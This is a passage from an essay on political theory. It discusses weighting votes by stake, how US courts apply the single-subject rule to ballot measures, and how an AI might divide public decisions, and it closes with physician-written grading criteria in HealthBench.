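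Each referendum gave people either a full vote or none, though a daily commuter had more to lose than someone who drove into town twice a year. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose instead that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests. They define interests broadly, closer to how well someone's life goes than to money, and strong feelings alone don't usually create a stake. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure of coherence, the principle would therefore give little extra say to someone who merely hates the way strangers dress.

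Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle explains much of what people already accept. Citizens have roughly equal stakes in a general election, so they get equal votes. A town decides about its own streets because outsiders have almost no stake in them. A person decides alone what to think and where to live because no one else has a real stake in it. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. Those who can't represent themselves, such as small children, keep their share of power, but trustees exercise it for them.

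### How the weights produce a ranking

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about what happens when people vote with these weights. Let I(x) stand for how well option x serves a person's interests. A function f converts this into a score, and f is concave, which means that each further improvement adds less to the score than the one before. The person's weight in a vote between x and y is

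|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

or the size of the gap between her two scores, whichever way it runs.

If f is the square root, for example, a badly off person who goes from 4 to 9 moves from a score of 2 to 3, and so has a weight of 1. A well-off person would have to go from 100 to 121 to have the same weight. The rule gives more priority to badly off people the more sharply f flattens out, and gives them none if f is a straight line.

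Now suppose everyone votes for whichever option serves her interests better. Each supporter of x adds her gap to the votes for x, and each supporter of y adds hers to the votes for y. The difference between the two sides is therefore

(sum of everyone's f(I(x))) − (sum of everyone's f(I(y)))

so x wins exactly when its total score is higher. Every option has a single total, and the votes just put the totals in order. With equal votes, a majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and yet another C to A. That can't happen here, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next in a circle. An option that everyone prefers also has to win.

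Each person's weight is set separately for each pair of options, even within one subject. Somebody might care a great deal whether the city picks A or B and hardly at all whether it picks B or C. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that giving her a medium weight throughout would misrepresent her on both questions. They admit that working out the weights pair by pair could be tedious.

Weighting votes by stake removes the need to divide decisions by subject. The city doesn't have to settle whether the festival is a health decision, because a stallholder's lost income and a patient's risk of pneumonia enter the same vote through the people who bear them. Calling the decision a trading permit or a crowd control measure changes nothing as long as the options stay the same. If the city votes on whole outcomes, it also avoids the contradiction that Dietrich and List found between separate publics.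 It would compare "festival with a crowd" and "no festival, no crowd", and "festival without a crowd" would not be on the list. But the list grows quickly. Ten linked yes-or-no questions can produce up to 1,024 outcomes, which is too many for people to vote on by hand but perhaps not for an AI.

### The festival with 100 people

Suppose the festival affects 100 people, and that f has already been applied to the stakes given here. Fifteen people are medically vulnerable and have a stake of 10 each in cancelling it. Twenty traders have a stake of 4 each in holding it, and 65 visitors have a stake of 1 each in holding it. If everyone has one vote, the festival goes ahead by 85 to 15. If votes are weighted by stake, the vulnerable people have 150 votes, the traders 80 and the visitors 65, so the city cancels the festival by 150 to 145.

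A third option shows why the weights have to change with the pair. Take the half-size festival in a park, the compromise that the joint committee might have reached:

| Option | Each vulnerable person (15) | Each trader (20) | Each visitor (65) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold as planned | 0 | 4 | 1 | 145 |
| Cancel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Half-size, in the park | 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 232 |

In a vote between cancelling and the park version, each vulnerable person has only 2 at stake, so the park version wins by 112 to 30. It also beats the original festival by 120 to 33. But if the city had given vulnerable people a fixed ten votes each on every festival question, they could have cancelled the park version too, again by 150 to 145. When weights are set separately for each pair of options, the compromise wins without any bargaining, but only if somebody has thought of it. As Berndt Rasmussen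 says, the rule picks the best option on the agenda, and a small group might keep a better one off it.

With the original two options, each visitor's stake could be set at 1.2 instead of 1, on the grounds that a yearly gathering matters more to a community than one missed lunch. The visitors would then have 78 votes, and the festival would go ahead by 158 to 150. Any stake above about 1.08 would change the result.

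No medical or economic fact determines whether the figure should be 1 or 1.2. Someone has to judge how much a year without the festival matters compared with a risk of serious illness, which is the same judgment the health and cultural publics were disputing. That judgment is now made when stakes are measured instead of in the vote, and it is harder to see there. A forum essay, *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, describes comparing different people's utility as "a political decision", which seems right here.

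A defender of weighted votes can say that errors in close cases don't matter much. If the true totals are 150 and 145, choosing the wrong option loses about 3 percent of the possible benefit. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, generalize this by measuring a voting rule's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total benefit to the chosen option's. If the city misjudges some people's stakes by up to a factor of three relative to other people's, the distortion is at most three times as great.

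They also give an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a proposal to allow taller buildings might provide affordable homes but cast shadows over existing ones. In their illustration, 10 percent of residents are renters who would each gain 100 from the proposal, and 90 percent are homeowners who would each lose 1. With equal votes, the proposal would fail, although it would do more than ten times as much good as harm. Because the gap is so large, an official who put the renters' stake at 10 instead of 100 would still get the right answer, so rough estimates can work much better than equal votes.

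This reply works well for mistakes, but it is less useful when people disagree about values. Somebody who thinks the festival is worth 5 to each visitor is making a value judgment, not a measurement error. On that view, the festival should go ahead by 405 to 150, and cancelling it would be a serious loss.

Berndt Rasmussen shows that the outcome depends heavily on how stakes are defined. She proves a general version of the theorem, in which the rule picks the best option by whatever standard of the common good is used to define the stakes. One such standard is how many people have enough. A person then gets one vote if the decision would move her across the line between enough and too little, and none otherwise. Suppose holding the festival would push all 15 vulnerable people below the line, and cancelling it would push all 20 traders below it. The visitors lose their votes and the festival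 goes ahead by 20 to 15. Under another standard, only whoever would end up worst off counts, so if that were one patient who caught the illness, she alone would decide.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that stakes should come from a theory of justice, because otherwise weighted voting might work against justice. They prefer a liberal and egalitarian theory. But people disagree about justice, and Berndt Rasmussen asks whether they should then vote on the definition of stakes, and with what weights. She doesn't claim to have a full answer, but she replies that equal voting has the same problem, since someone always has to decide who gets the equal votes, as in Stockholm. She also reports an experiment about a planned building site, in which participants preferred giving more votes to residents with more at stake. The result is encouraging, but the participants were told what the stakes were.

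In practice, a government would probably use rough indicators such as where people live or what work they do. *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* argues for weighting votes by age on similar grounds. Such indicators are easy to collect and hard to fake, but they bring back some of the problems with categories. If the city gives ten votes to everyone over 70, a healthy 71-year-old cyclist gets more say than a 69-year-old man with one lung, who may have more at stake.

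### Weighting domains instead of people

An AI might score the decision for each domain and give every domain equal weight, which avoids measuring each person's stake. Suppose cancelling the festival scores +0.9 for health, −0.6 for the economy and −0.2 for culture. The sum is +0.1, so the AI cancels it. Then the city reorganises its departments and splits the economy into trade and employment. Cancelling is as bad for each as it was for the whole economy, so each scores −0.6. The sum is now −0.5 and the festival goes ahead, although nobody gained or lost anything from the reorganisation.

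One way to correct this is to split a domain's weight among its parts. If trade and employment each count for half, each contributes −0.3 and the sum returns to +0.1. But this works only if everyone agrees that employment is part of the economy and not a separate domain that the city had overlooked. It also fixes the economy's influence at one-third of the total, whether the traders would lose an afternoon's income or their homes.

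Companies that give one vote per share don't have this problem. A shareholder who divides 100 shares between two accounts still has 100 votes. Splitting likewise has no effect under a rule for the festival if the weights depend on something that relabelling doesn't change, and if the rule counts each part of it exactly once. The weights could depend on changes in people's overall interests. If a trader's stake of 4 consists of 3 for lost sales and 1 for having to let an assistant go, the total is 4 whether the city lists these under one heading or two.

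Counting each stake exactly once is easy to get wrong. Suppose the trade department enters a stake of 4 for each trader's lost income, and the employment department enters another 4 for the same income. The traders then have 160 votes instead of 80, and the festival goes ahead by 225 to 150. A city that measured stakes department by department could therefore bring back the splitting problem even without a vote of domains. To prevent this, somebody has to assess each person's situation as a whole.

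People are harder to split than domains, but someone still has to decide how small a stake can be and still count. If 1,000 people planned to watch the cooking online and would each lose 0.01 by missing it, they add ten votes between them, and the festival goes ahead by 155 to 150. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives everyone with a stake some power, so it has to include the viewers. This is a milder form of the problem with the all-affected principle, because each additional viewer changes the result very little, although a million of them would decide it by themselves.

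### An equal budget for everyone

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, ask why people with two nationalities may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in one election. They start from a different idea of equality, that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. A person with interests in several places should therefore get one fixed amount of voting power and divide it among the decisions made there, giving more to those in which she has more at stake.

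Letting people divide one vote among several decisions is practical, because they show what matters to them by how they divide it and no official has to measure their stakes. But it treats people badly if they have a lot at stake in every decision. Suppose the city makes ten decisions in a month, and the outbreak gives each of the 15 vulnerable people an equally large stake in all of them. Each puts a tenth of a vote on every decision, including the one about the festival. The 65 visitors care only about the festival, so each puts a whole vote on it. The vulnerable people then have 1.5 votes between them on the festival, and the visitors have 65.

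Flanigan and colleagues find the same weakness in a more detailed scheme. Voters receive equal budgets to spread over several elections, and the weight they put on each election uses up budget in proportion to its square. If they vote honestly and believe that their influence is proportional to that weight, someone with three times as much at stake in one election as in another will give the first three times the weight. The scheme then limits how bad each result can be, but the limit loosens as people's total stakes become more unequal.

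They suggest choosing the list of elections so that the totals come out roughly level. A vote on buses matters most to people without cars, for instance, so the organisers could pair it with a vote on potholes, which matters most to drivers. Then they notice the drivers who live next to a proposed bus stop and have a lot at stake in both. A further election might balance things for them, but it could upset the balance between the other two groups. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some of the power that the author of a partition has. (The scheme is still worth considering where the public would never accept officials handing extra votes to particular groups.)

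In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) reject both Goodin and Tanasoca's equal budgets and the way Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie stakes to justice. Against equal budgets, they imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and so acquires an interest in its border rules. France has more influence in the world than Sweden, so Albert already has more power, and under equal budgets his Australian vote would have to count for less than Brita's. They find this unfair because the rules matter just as much to him. They think equal budgets equalise votes for the sake of equality, without regard for why people want votes, which is to have some control over their own lives.

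Under their own rule, a person's weight on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests compared with everyone else's. Her weights on other decisions and the pursuit of social justice make no difference. The festival calculation could follow this rule with almost no change, as long as the stakes don't include extra priority for the badly off.

One of their objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey is that extra votes may not help the people who receive them. A poor man with mistaken views about justice might vote for a politician who makes him poorer, get more votes as a result, and re-elect the politician. This could happen, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey can only hope that good public debate makes it rare. Berndt Rasmussen shows that voters needn't be selfish for the theorem to hold, because those who vote correctly for the common interest instead of their own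 can only add votes to the better option. But the poor man is wrong about both his own interest and the common interest, so this result doesn't cover him.

Angell and Huseby also say that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two people who are equally well off by the standards of justice have equal stakes, even if a decision affects one enormously and the other barely. That doesn't fit the formula, because the weight is a gap between two options, which is small for someone the decision barely affects and large for someone it affects enormously. A sharply curved f could still give a very poor person with a little to gain more weight than a comfortable person with a lot to gain. Some people will object to that, and others will consider it the purpose of the weighting.

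Angell and Huseby's most serious objection is that the rule builds one theory of justice into everybody's votes, although people disagree about justice and have not agreed to that theory. But their own rule has a milder form of the same problem. To apply it, someone must know which interests a decision affects, how important each one is, and which to leave out as offensive. They also think it reasonable to give autonomy more weight when a person has little of it, partly so that billionaires won't dominate, but they leave open how much more, which is a question about fair distribution. Under either rule, someone has to choose the exact weights, such as 1 or 1.2.

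### If the stakes are known, why vote?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an official can know how much a decision affects each person without knowing which option that person favours. A city may know, for example, that a new road will greatly affect everyone in a village without knowing who wants it. This is their reply to the objection that an official who knew everyone's stakes well enough to assign the votes could add up the stakes and announce the winner. Berndt Rasmussen agrees that weighting the votes usually takes less information than finding the best option directly. The official has to know the size of each person's stake, while the voters show which option they favour and the weighted count adds up the results.

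The reply is strongest for cases like the village. It is weaker for the festival, because the city can infer from a person's damaged lungs both that she has a lot at stake and which outcome is in her interest. An AI that works out people's idealized values is supposed to know which outcome those values favor for everyone. If its predictions are correct, it would learn nothing new about the totals from a vote.

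Some evidence on predicting the direction comes from Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of the choices and tested them on others. The models generally predicted individual choices better than assuming that left-wing people always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing people the other's. They also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted when only a sample had answered. Models from that period, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old, and newer ones might well do better. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found almost no correlation between how individual people rated violations of privacy and how AI copies of the same people rated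 them. An AI copy that is useful for predicting someone's views on party politics may therefore be useless on other subjects that person cares about.

Both comparisons were possible because the real people had given answers, but nobody has ever given their idealized answer. An election could usefully warn that the AI has misjudged what people want now, but the AI could always attribute the difference to their not having thought about it enough. So the reply about direction is much weaker for an AI that predicts well, and people have no straightforward way to find out whether it does.

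Brighouse and Fleurbaey give another reason for voting, which doesn't depend on the information votes provide. They think people have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognise them as able to do so, and that voting serves this interest as well as producing a result. This would justify asking the city's residents about the festival even if the AI could predict their answers perfectly, though during an outbreak the vote might have to be quick.

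Idealized values also create a problem for the theorem, which is about interests. Suppose one of the 15 vulnerable people has played at the festival for 40 years and, after full reflection, would rather take the risk than see it cancelled. If the AI weights her vote by the danger to her health but casts it according to her values, she adds 10 votes for the festival, which goes ahead by 155 to 140. If it measures her stake by everything she cares about, the two outcomes are nearly equal for her, so she might have only 2 votes, and the festival goes ahead by 147 to 140. If it casts her 10 votes to protect her health regardless of her values, the city cancels the festival by 150 to 145.

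## Ballot measures limited to one subject

American courts often have to classify a decision by subject, which a city can avoid by weighting votes by stake. In *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, Marshfield (2026) counts 24 states where citizens can put their own proposals, or initiatives, to a statewide vote. In 18 of them, each initiative may cover only one subject, and most states have a similar rule for their legislatures. Judges can keep a measure with two subjects off the ballot, or void it after voters approve it. A Canadian court can decide what a law is mainly about and treat the rest as side effects, but an American court applying this rule has to decide whether the rest amounts to a second subject.

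The single-subject rule has led to thousands of cases, according to Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*. With so many rulings, researchers can check whether judges find fewer subjects in measures they are likely to favour.

### How judges count subjects

The rule is mainly meant to prevent two practices. In logrolling, sponsors combine proposals that would each fail alone. If 30 percent of voters want a stadium and a different 30 percent want a zoo, a measure that builds both might pass with 60 percent. In riding, sponsors attach an unpopular proposal to a popular one. Judges also hope that shorter, simpler measures will confuse fewer voters.

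State constitutions rarely define "subject", and any set of proposals can count as one subject if it is described broadly enough. As a Montana court observed, an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could rewrite nearly the whole state constitution. A narrow enough reading can also split even the simplest idea into two subjects.

Courts have developed different tests for whether a ballot measure covers one subject. Under California's lenient test, the parts of a measure must be "reasonably germane" to one another. Washington requires a "rational unity" among them. Florida's stricter test requires "oneness of purpose", and judges there have considered whether a voter might want one part of a measure without another. In 1998 the Florida Supreme Court rejected an initiative to protect patients' choice of health care provider from limits set "by law or contract". The court found two subjects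 because a voter might want to stop the government from restricting that choice but still let private insurers do so. Marshfield objects that judges can imagine such a voter for almost any proposal.

Court rulings on whether a ballot measure covers a single subject are hard to predict. *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (Hasen and Matsusaka, 2010) describes two rulings that a Florida court issued on the same day in 2006. The court rejected a plan for an independent commission to draw election districts, partly because it considered state and congressional districts separate subjects. But it allowed a ban on both same-sex marriage and civil unions because it considered both parts to be about marriage.

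### Abortion and transgender care in one law

In 2023 Nebraska's legislature considered one bill to restrict abortion and another to restrict transgender care for minors. The abortion bill stalled because it didn't have enough votes to end a filibuster. The other bill had enough votes, so its supporters added a ban on most abortions after 12 weeks. Legislators voted 34 to 14 that the addition was relevant to the bill, and the combined version became law in May. Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions in the state, sued, arguing that the law had two subjects.

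Planned Parenthood lost in the lower court and again in July 2024, when the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *Planned Parenthood of the Heartland v. Hilgers*. The state argued that judges should start from the subject in the bill's title, "public health and welfare". Planned Parenthood wanted them to work out the bill's main purpose from its contents. The majority found support for both methods in earlier cases and said it didn't have to choose, because the law met the single-subject rule under either. It reasoned that "public health and welfare" was no broader than "taxation and revenue", which the court had accepted in 1992. Under the second method, the law's main purpose could be described as regulating medical care.

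Planned Parenthood replied that restricting abortion does nothing to restrict transgender care, and vice versa. The majority cited a 1905 case about a bill to encourage beet sugar and chicory production. The two products have little to do with each other, but encouraging both served the bill's aim of building up manufacturing.

Justice Lindsey Miller-Lerman dissented on this point, arguing that the majority had invented a purpose and then compared each half of the law with it. Miller-Lerman thought judges should compare the halves with each other, and that these two were unrelated. Justice Jonathan Papik agreed with the majority's result but also disliked looking for a purpose, because a law's purpose can be stated broadly or narrowly (the difficulty Herbert Simon had with the typist). Papik preferred an old Minnesota test, which asks whether the subjects are so "dissimilar and discordant"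 that nobody could fairly connect them. Miller-Lerman relied on similar language but reached the opposite conclusion.

The Nebraska court said that it is usually stricter with constitutional amendments proposed by voters, partly because they are harder to undo than ordinary laws. In 2020 it held that a ballot proposal on medical marijuana contained more than one subject, but it has accepted a law covering two unrelated kinds of care as having a single subject.

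In 2025, Missouri's legislature similarly proposed a constitutional amendment that would ban both most abortions and transgender treatment for minors. The League of Women Voters argued that the second ban had nothing to do with the measure's stated subject, reproductive health care. The state's appeals court disagreed, reasoning that surgery and hormones might affect the ability to reproduce (KCUR, 2025). Nebraska's judges had grouped the same two matters under a different subject, medical care. Missouri's voters rejected the amendment in November 2026 (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban*).

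### Whether judges' politics affect the count

John Matsusaka, who studies direct democracy at the University of Southern California, and the law professor Richard Hasen tested whether judges are neutral when they count the subjects in a ballot measure. They summarise the results in *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases*. Their data cover 765 votes by appeal and supreme court judges in 154 cases from 1997 to 2006 in California, Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Washington.

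They classed each judge as a Democrat or a Republican. If they had no direct evidence of a judge's party, they used the party of the governor who had nominated the judge. About 70 percent were Democrats. They labelled 57 percent of the initiatives conservative, such as one denying benefits to illegal immigrants, and 24 percent liberal, such as environmental rules. The other 19 percent, including measures on gambling, had no clear leaning. A judge "agreed" with an initiative if a Democrat was judging a liberal one or a Republican a conservative one, and otherwise "disagreed". (Read literally, this makes every judge disagree with the gambling measures, which would blur the comparison a little.)

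| How courts enforced the rule | Upheld when the judge agreed | Upheld when the judge disagreed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely (California, Washington) | 88.3% | 80.6% | 7.7 |
| Strictly (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% | 41.1% | 42.1 |

Judges in the strict states upheld initiatives they were likely to favour only about 5 percentage points less often than judges in the lenient states did. For initiatives they were likely to oppose, the difference was almost 40 points. If strict judges were simply better at spotting second subjects, they should have found more of them in both kinds of initiative.

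To check whether other factors could explain the pattern, Matsusaka and Hasen controlled for the level of the court, features of the measure such as its word count, and features of the judge such as the years left until the next election. Agreement still strongly predicted votes in the strict states but not in the lenient ones.

The coding is crude, since plenty of Democrats favour some conservative measures, but random mistakes of that kind would usually make the gap look smaller. A more serious problem is that most of the judges were Democrats and most of the initiatives were conservative, so many of the disagreements must have involved Democrats judging conservative measures. If conservative sponsors in the strict states tended to write broader measures, their drafting would explain some of the gap. Controlling for length only partly solves this, because a short measure can still have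 two subjects. The strict and lenient states may also differ in other ways, and with only five states it is hard to be sure that strictness itself makes judges more political.

The study also can't show which rulings were right, because nobody has a neutral definition of a subject to judge them by. Nor does it show that the judges acted in bad faith. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?*, Matsusaka and Hasen say that the partisanship need not be deliberate and appears when judges have no neutral principle to guide them. A later study by Gilbert, which Marshfield cites, found that both law and ideology affected the rulings. That seems likely, since even the strict judges upheld four in ten of the measures they were expected to dislike.

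### A test based on what voters want

In 2010, the law professors Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert proposed a clearer definition that might help judges do better. Instead of having to say what a subject is, a court would ask whether voters' support for one part of a measure depends on whether the other part becomes law. If it does for most voters, they need to decide both parts at once, so the measure has one subject. Otherwise, their preferences are separable and the parts belong in separate measures.

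Suppose a measure would establish a yearly street-food festival and pay for extra buses that weekend. Two voters rank the possible results:

| Result | Rosa | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Festival and buses | 1st | 1st |
| Festival only | 2nd | 2nd |
| Buses only | 3rd | 4th |
| Neither | 4th | 3rd |

Suppose a ballot measure would provide both buses and a festival. Rosa wants the buses whether or not there is a festival, and the festival whether or not there are buses, so her preferences are separable. Karl wants the buses only if there is a festival, because he thinks they would run empty without one. He can't say how he would vote on the buses until he knows about the festival. If most voters are like Rosa, the measure has two subjects, and if most are like Karl, it has one, regardless of whether buses and festivals both count as "culture".

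Voting on linked questions separately can produce a result that every voter opposes. Suppose a city votes on whether to build a clinic, a market hall and a theatre. Each of three voters wants a different two of them. All three would rather build nothing than build everything, because they think paying for all three projects would be ruinous.

| | Clinic | Market hall | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
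| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If they vote for the projects they want, each one passes by two to one. The city builds all three, although everyone would have preferred that it build none. *A problem with referendums* gives an example of such a paradox from a real vote on the internet, and compares several remedies. One is to vote on the projects in turn. Once the clinic and the market hall have passed, everybody votes against the theatre, so the city doesn't build all three. But if the theatre came first and the clinic last, the city would go without a clinic, so whoever sets the order has a good deal of power.

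Cooter and Gilbert's test would let a sponsor put the projects in one measure, because voters' preferences on them are not separable. That prevents the paradox, since voters would unanimously reject a measure to build all three. A sensible sponsor would propose two, but would still have to choose which two.

### The dispute over packages

Hasen and Matsusaka object that the test would also block packages that do people good. In their example, three voters consider two projects, and the numbers show how much each voter gains or loses:

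| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +100 | −1 | −1 | +98 |
| Project B | −1 | +100 | −1 | +98 |
| Both | +99 | +99 | −2 | +196 |

Each project loses by two to one if the group votes on it alone, but the package wins by two to one and leaves the group much better off. Everyone's preferences are separable, so a court using the test would forbid the package.

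In *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, Cooter and Gilbert (2010) accept that a particular package can help but say that the average one probably does harm. Bargains usually work well when the people affected can negotiate easily, but tens of thousands of voters can't negotiate at all, and the sponsors who write the packages don't represent them. Suppose three voters consider a package of two projects, each of which would give its one supporter 3 and take 2 from each of the others. The package would pass by two votes to one, and the group would lose 2 overall. Neither side has counted how many real packages help and how many do harm, so Cooter and Gilbert's claim about the average rests on theory.

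The other, practical objection is that courts would probably have to learn voters' preferences from polls, whose results depend on wording and which campaigners would try to influence. Hasen and Matsusaka imagine an advertisement telling voters that same-sex marriage and civil unions are the "same issue". They expect the polls to conflict and judges to fall back on their own guesses, in a system that would encourage them to strike down more measures.

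Cooter and Gilbert reply that their test at least depends on something objective. They argue that sponsors could draft measures to pass it, fewer cases would reach court, and judges' politics would matter in fewer of those that did. Because judges already let their politics affect the traditional tests, Cooter and Gilbert see no reason why their own test would make things worse. This is a fair answer if the alternative is Florida's strict test, but a weaker one if it is California's lenient test, under which politics made much less difference. According to Marshfield, courts haven't taken up the new test, so nobody knows how judges would use it.

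Marshfield would rather have courts defer to the voters. He read the records of 63 state constitutional conventions that discussed the rule, going back to 1837, and concludes that most courts have misunderstood its history. Early legislatures spent much of their time on private and local laws, such as individual divorces and payments to particular towns, and their members traded votes to pass them. The rule was a response to this vote trading and to the mess of uncatalogued laws it produced. Marshfield finds nothing in the debates that requires courts to stop groups of voters from joining together to support a general policy.

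Marshfield also thinks majorities often form by combining provisions in one measure. Suppose 10 percent of voters want no limits on abortion, 41 percent want it to be legal with limits late in pregnancy, and 49 percent want to keep a strict ban. A measure that allows abortion with late limits passes with 51 percent, because the first group prefers it to the ban. But a judge who checks whether some voters like only part of the measure could strike it down. Marshfield cites research suggesting that voters handle complicated packages quite well if both sides campaign. Missouri's result in 2026 fits this, though we can't tell from it which half of the amendment voters were rejecting.

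He advises courts to accept any general policy measure with a rational unifying theme and to be stricter only with private or local benefits. If they find two subjects, they could put the parts to voters as separate questions instead of throwing out the whole measure. His model is Washington's lenient approach. Even so, in September 2026 the Washington Supreme Court struck down an entire initiative protecting access to natural gas, which voters had approved two years earlier, because it had more than one subject (*Climate Solutions, et al. v. State of Washington, et al*, 2026).

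### Could separability divide an AI's decisions?

The judges' votes are the best available evidence that when someone sorts decisions by subject, their values affect the sorting. The votes don't prove that this must happen with every partition, and the effect was small in the lenient states. But judges there mostly avoided drawing lines by upholding almost every measure. An AI with issue-specific bases can't do that, because it has to choose a public for each decision. It might sort more consistently than a bench of Democrats and Republicans, but that wouldn't make its sorting neutral, since a bench made up entirely of Democrats would also be consistent.

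Separability looks like a better basis for dividing decisions than headings such as "health", because different publics can answer separable questions independently. An AI that models people's values could check for separability person by person instead of relying on polls, which an advertising campaign can sway.

The AI would still have to know whose preferences to check. During the outbreak, the city must decide whether to hold the festival and whether to tell residents to stay at home. The people most at risk want the festival cancelled and the notice sent, whatever happens on the other question. The stallholders want the festival only if there is no notice. The two questions are therefore separate for the people most at risk but linked for the stallholders. Cooter and Gilbert can use the preferences of a majority of the state's voters because those voters are already defined by law. But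 the AI was supposed to use the partition to work out which people to ask.

Asking everyone doesn't remove the difficulty. If a majority decides, the stallholders are too few to change the result, so the city may separate two questions that they can only answer together. If the city separates questions only when every resident can answer them separately, one person who sees a link can keep them together, and nearly everything soon ends up in a single domain with a single public. Idealization may join still more questions, because better-informed people will notice more links, such as a shared budget, although they will also drop some that rest on mistakes.

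Whether preferences are separable also depends on how the questions are worded. Suppose a resident wants the museum and the library each open on Sundays, whether or not the other is open. If the city asks about each building, her preferences are separable. If it asks whether the museum should open on Sundays and whether the library should keep the same Sunday hours as the museum, her preferences aren't separable, because she wants the hours to match only if the museum opens. Both pairs of questions cover the same four outcomes, so a division based on separability can change when the same choices are described differently but just as accurately.

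Deciding questions separately can leave a group worse off, even when the questions are unrelated. In Hasen and Matsusaka's example, no voter's answer on one project depends on the other, but deciding the projects separately still leaves the group worse off by 196. Christiano's argument for letting the same people decide several questions therefore applies to unrelated questions too.

Separability is more useful for ruling out a division than for choosing one. If the stallholders would change their answer about the festival after hearing about the notice, the city has good reason not to give those two decisions to publics that never talk to each other. The city would still have to decide which public, if either, should get both.

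## AI models whose health answers are graded by physicians

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, scores an AI model's answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. It resembles an issue-specific base in that the subject determines whose judgment counts, although that judgment comes from physicians rather than the people whose health is at stake.

### How the scoring works

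OpenAI developed the test's 5,000 conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus*. Each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't contain and carries between −10 and +10 points. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is then

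(points for all the criteria met) ÷ (all the positive points available)

and a model's overall result is its average over the conversations, with anything below zero counted as zero.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 of the physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. OpenAI, which evidently measured agreement differently, found that physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75 percent of the time and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

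Differences between physicians, such as how strict or lenient they are, account for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8 percent, and the rest comes from the particular case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information that the user could have supplied, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

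Borgohain and Mariathas also had three AI models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. By majority vote, the models classed about 70 percent as normative, meaning that they call for a judgment about what is appropriate. The physicians have what Dietrich and List call an expert right, which rests on knowledge. That right is easy to defend for the dose of a drug but harder to defend for how much reassurance a worried person should get, where patients have at least as good a claim to set the standard.

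### Who decides what counts as health

Physicians wrote the criteria, but OpenAI built the test and so made the final decisions about its content. Its definition of health is fairly loose. When Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of the test for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, they had to drop a conversation that asked for a translation from English into French. Other test developers also define health broadly. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes 75 American cases under health administration, 50 of which concern requests for an insurer's approval or the insurer's review of treatment. An economist could reasonably call those decisions about spending.

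The boundary of what counts as a health question has also moved. In September 2026 OpenAI released a test for mental health conversations, made with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) mentions difficult relationships and everyday stress among the things people discuss with AI, and presents the test as covering much more than emergencies. On that view, mental health experts might set the standard for advice about a quarrel between sisters over their mother's house. They may well give good advice about it, but so might a lawyer or a relative.

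OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT for "health and wellness", so users can partly sort their own conversations by choosing where to have them. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, instead divides health by user, testing only clinicians' questions. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that it covers consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians review each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

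A Chinese counterpart described by Zheng and colleagues gives some idea of what such criteria reward. Chinese physicians wrote 2,500 cases or adapted them from real ones, with 30 equally weighted criteria for each. Other physicians answered 285 of the cases and met only about a third of the criteria on average, while the AI models met between 40 and 52 percent. Long, comprehensive answers do well on a checklist, but busy physicians tend not to write them.

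### The price of a coil

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. One question was how much it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted, whether the user has to pay for it herself, and what the side effects are. Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals fit coils free, that private doctors' fees vary, and that a pharmacy charges about 150 to 300 rupees for a copper one. It also listed side effects and said when to see a doctor. The grader marked the answer wrong because the criterion required information on American insurance coverage and a price range in dollars.

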